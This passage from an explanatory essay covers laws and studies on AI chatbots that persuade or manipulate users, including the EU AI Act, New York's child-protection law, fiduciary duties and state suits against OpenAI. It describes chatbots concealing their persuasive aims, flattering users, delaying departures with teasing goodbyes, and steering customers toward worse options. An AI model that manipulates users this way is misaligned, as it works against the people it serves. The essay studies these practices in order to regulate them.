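Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether an AI label makes people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who was told that an AI wrote the message believed it.

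Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only until they learned which was which. These studies mostly compared an AI label with a human one. A disclosure law adds an AI label where there was none, and Gallegos and colleagues found a difference of only 0.11 points between an AI label and no label.

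Disclosure might work differently for a chatbot than for a written message, because people can forget what they are talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbots to identify themselves. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was always instructed to persuade using facts and to conceal that it was trying to persuade, and only the disclosure around the chat window differed.

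| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A card and a permanent banner saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

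Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved its influence. People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their own minds, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and supported tougher penalties for the campaign behind it. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't simply given up on the conversation.

This is the strongest evidence so far for any disclosure rule, but it concerns a rule that no legislature has applied to chatbots in general. The participants also learned that the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, which would make most people wary. An operator with less incriminating instructions might lose less influence by publishing them. Users may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an operator could misreport its aims, so someone would have to audit the disclosures.

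Operators may also adapt. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The chatbot in the British experiment couldn't adapt this way because the researchers gave it no information about what each person had seen, but a company could let its system adjust.

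### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU also bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its first prohibition covers an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
2. the objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
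3. the person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
4. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Like the first, it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to decide.

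The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 largely close an apparent loophole that the word "purposefully" leaves for a companion that learned from users' ratings to plead with them. The guidelines accept that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from training on human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. The Act's preamble adds that the ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm.

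The guidelines help the widower less on vulnerability. They say that loneliness, which anyone may experience, is not a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it might still fall under the first prohibition. The second might cover him if he is old, but a regulator would have to show that the app exploited a weakness that came from his age.

### Proving distortion and harm

Suppose the airline's assistant talks a customer who is short of money into taking the $150 voucher instead of the $420 refund. The airline could be liable, because Article 5 applies to companies that use an AI system as well as to those that supply it. A regulator that had the hidden instruction could show that the airline meant to push vouchers. The regulator would still have to show that the instruction was meant to impair the customer's judgement, which ordinary advertising does not necessarily do,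 and that she would otherwise have taken the refund.

Experiments can establish this for a group more easily than for one person. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, 61.4% of purchase decisions switched to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, and 28.3% with the helpful one. If everyone who switched with the helpful assistant would also have switched with the manipulative one, the share of switches that the manipulation caused is:

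(61.4 − 28.3) / 61.4 = 0.54

The manipulation is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have caused any one customer's switch. That estimate comes from an experiment with a clearly best option and a comparison group. The widower's case has neither, so nobody knows what he would have done with a companion that behaved differently for two years.

"Significant harm" is also hard to apply to small losses. The airline's customer loses $270, which may be serious for her but trivial by the standards of a law designed to prevent grave abuses. If 10,000 customers each lost that much, the total would be $2.7 million. The first prohibition refers to harm to a group, which gives a regulator some basis for adding up such losses, but no court seems to have decided whether many small losses count as one significant harm.

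Without these conditions, the ban could cover any effective advertisement, or a health app that nagged people to stop smoking. But an operator that takes a little from each of many users is unlikely to break the law in any individual case, and if users become dependent gradually, there may be no single decision for a regulator to examine. No regulator seems to have fined a company for manipulation under Article 5.

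### New York's list of banned features

New York's second law avoids most of these problems by banning specific features, whether or not anyone can prove harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 48 of the General Business Law. It protects only people under 18. It covers almost any chatbot that gives them continuing, adaptive responses, including general assistants, but exempts systems confined to customer service or technical help.

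The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" chatbot features. Under the bill, a chatbot talking with a minor may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, make emotional appeals or present output as its personal opinion. It may not encourage the user to keep their conversations secret or avoid professional help. It also may not use health or other personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

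Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said in remarks quoted by the Associated Press that several of these categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague. The objection has some force because the bill doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and the three researchers who rated AI outputs for sycophancy in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* agreed barely more often than chance. An AI tutor that tells a struggling pupil "you're getting much better at this" might be flattering her or accurately reporting her progress.

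The limit on memory could also prevent a chatbot from recognising that a young user is getting worse. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been hurting himself, the bill appears to forbid the chatbot from using that information on Wednesday. The chatbot would still have to respond to any signs of self-harm in what he says on Wednesday, because Article 47 requires a protocol for them. According to Geo News (2026), Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" such information, but the bill restricts its use and doesn't mention storing it.

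The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the bill, warned that poorer students might lose AI tools they use in place of a private tutor. It also objected to age checks. An operator must establish that users are adults before offering them any of the listed features and can't just take their word for it, so adults who want a companion with a memory will have to prove their age.

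Supporters reply that the harm to children is too serious to wait for better definitions. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, cites Adam Raine, a teenager whose family say he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express, Hochul's office cited research by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Those figures show how many teenagers the law could affect, not how many are harmed. On vagueness, supporters can point out that the attorney general may issue regulations, and that older consumer laws also ban "deceptive" conduct and leave courts to interpret the word.

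There is some evidence that the ban targets the right features. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated two chatbot styles, one relational and one open about being a machine. They felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 compared with 2.83) and trusted it slightly more, but did not find it significantly more helpful. A chatbot could apparently become less intimate without seeming less useful. That change might not make teenagers better off, however. The British adults studied by Kirk and colleagues were neither happier nor less lonely after a month with a colder system than after a month with a warmer one.

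The list may also miss the tactic that worked best in the companion app experiments, a teasing goodbye such as "I want to say one more thing". This isn't flattery, claims no relationship and makes no obvious emotional appeal. The bill bans output that optimises engagement, but only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general could add to the list features that simulate companionship, but might have to interpret that category broadly to include the tactic.

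### A duty to be on the user's side

Operators can respond to any list of banned tactics by finding others. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a more general duty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act in another person's interest. These professionals know a great deal about their clients, who depend on them and can't easily check their work. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position and should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Under his fairly modest version, companies could still make money from personal data, but they could not win people's trust and then use what they had learned against them, as a con artist does.

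Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in 2020, proposing "AI loyalty", the principle that a system should minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put the user first. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out how to build and audit such a system. Designers would establish whom it serves and what is in those people's best interests, then test whether it acts loyally and carefully towards them. Under this duty, an agent negotiating for the translator could not accept a worse rate to favour a client whose company was a valued customer of the operator.

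Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. When a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, its shareholders benefit at the expense of many users. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from reducing their power.

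Balkin replied that directors have never been free to break the law for profit. If a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders would have to accept lower returns, as they do when a factory has to control its pollution. That seems legally right, but in practice a court that took the duty seriously might have to forbid a company's main source of income, and many judges would prefer to interpret the duty narrowly.

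The conflict is smaller for an assistant funded by subscriptions than for a social network funded by advertising, because the translator can stop paying if the service is bad. The conflict grows as leaving becomes harder. Judges would also have to decide what her interests are. The reader whose taste changed from articles to clips had two conflicting sets of preferences, and a duty of loyalty doesn't specify which to serve.

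Evidence from finance suggests that the duty can change behaviour. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states that did and did not impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. They estimated that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But advice about a sister, unlike an annuity, has no return that anyone can calculate. No country seems to have imposed a general duty of loyalty on chatbot operators, so there is no direct test.

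### What the states allege against OpenAI

Most enforcement so far has used older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages. That December, 42 American attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

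On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that as a result it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves. They also allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance. They want penalties, the profits made from young users who were harmed, and orders changing how ChatGPT operates.

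No court has established any of this. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The states will have to prove what ChatGPT did and that its design caused the harm they describe.

If the states win only on their claims about misleading safety statements, OpenAI could comply by advertising more carefully and leave the product as it is. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the suits also challenge the design itself. A ruling on the design could affect how every company trains its chatbots, including for adults.

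### Pressure without a false statement

The widower's renewal notice accurately and plainly states what he will lose if he doesn't pay. The goodbye tactic can also be truthful if the chatbot really has something to add. The table shows how each rule applies to both cases.

| Rule | Renewal notice | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | No help: he knows it is an AI | No help |
| Disclosure of aims | Little help: he understands the aim and still faces the loss | May help him to recognise the tactic |
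| Article 5, manipulative techniques | Probably lawful: he can make an informed decision | Possibly manipulative, but the harm is probably too small |
| Article 5, vulnerability | Only if it exploits his age, a disability or a specific social situation, and harms him significantly | The same conditions apply |
| New York's Article 48 | Protects only minors | Protects only minors, and may not cover the tactic |
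| Duty of loyalty | Probably forbids holding back a copy of his record to make him pay | Probably forbids delaying him for the operator's benefit |

The duty of loyalty is the only one of these rules that clearly covers the renewal notice, because it concerns how the operator uses its position rather than what the user believes. A doctor who withheld a patient's records unless she paid for another year of treatment would breach his duty, even if he explained the terms honestly.

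Article 48 addresses the source of the pressure differently. A companion that can't draw on what a teenager confided last month has less to pressure him with when he wants to leave. Adults might not accept losing that memory, since it is much of what the widower values. For them, a right to take the memory elsewhere, or a duty like China's to let users leave promptly, would reduce the pressure without removing the benefit.

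American consumer law may already reach some of these cases, because it bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Under the federal test, a practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has also used a law on online subscriptions against Amazon, which agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. A regulator could bring a similar case against a companion app that obstructed cancellation, though it would have to show that losing a companion's memory is a substantial injury.

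These rules do little to help the translator when the operator raises its fee. Even a loyal lawyer may charge a great deal, and the operator's increase is neither deceptive nor hidden. Much of the translator's dependence comes from her clients' expectations, so a court would struggle to find that the operator wrongfully created it.
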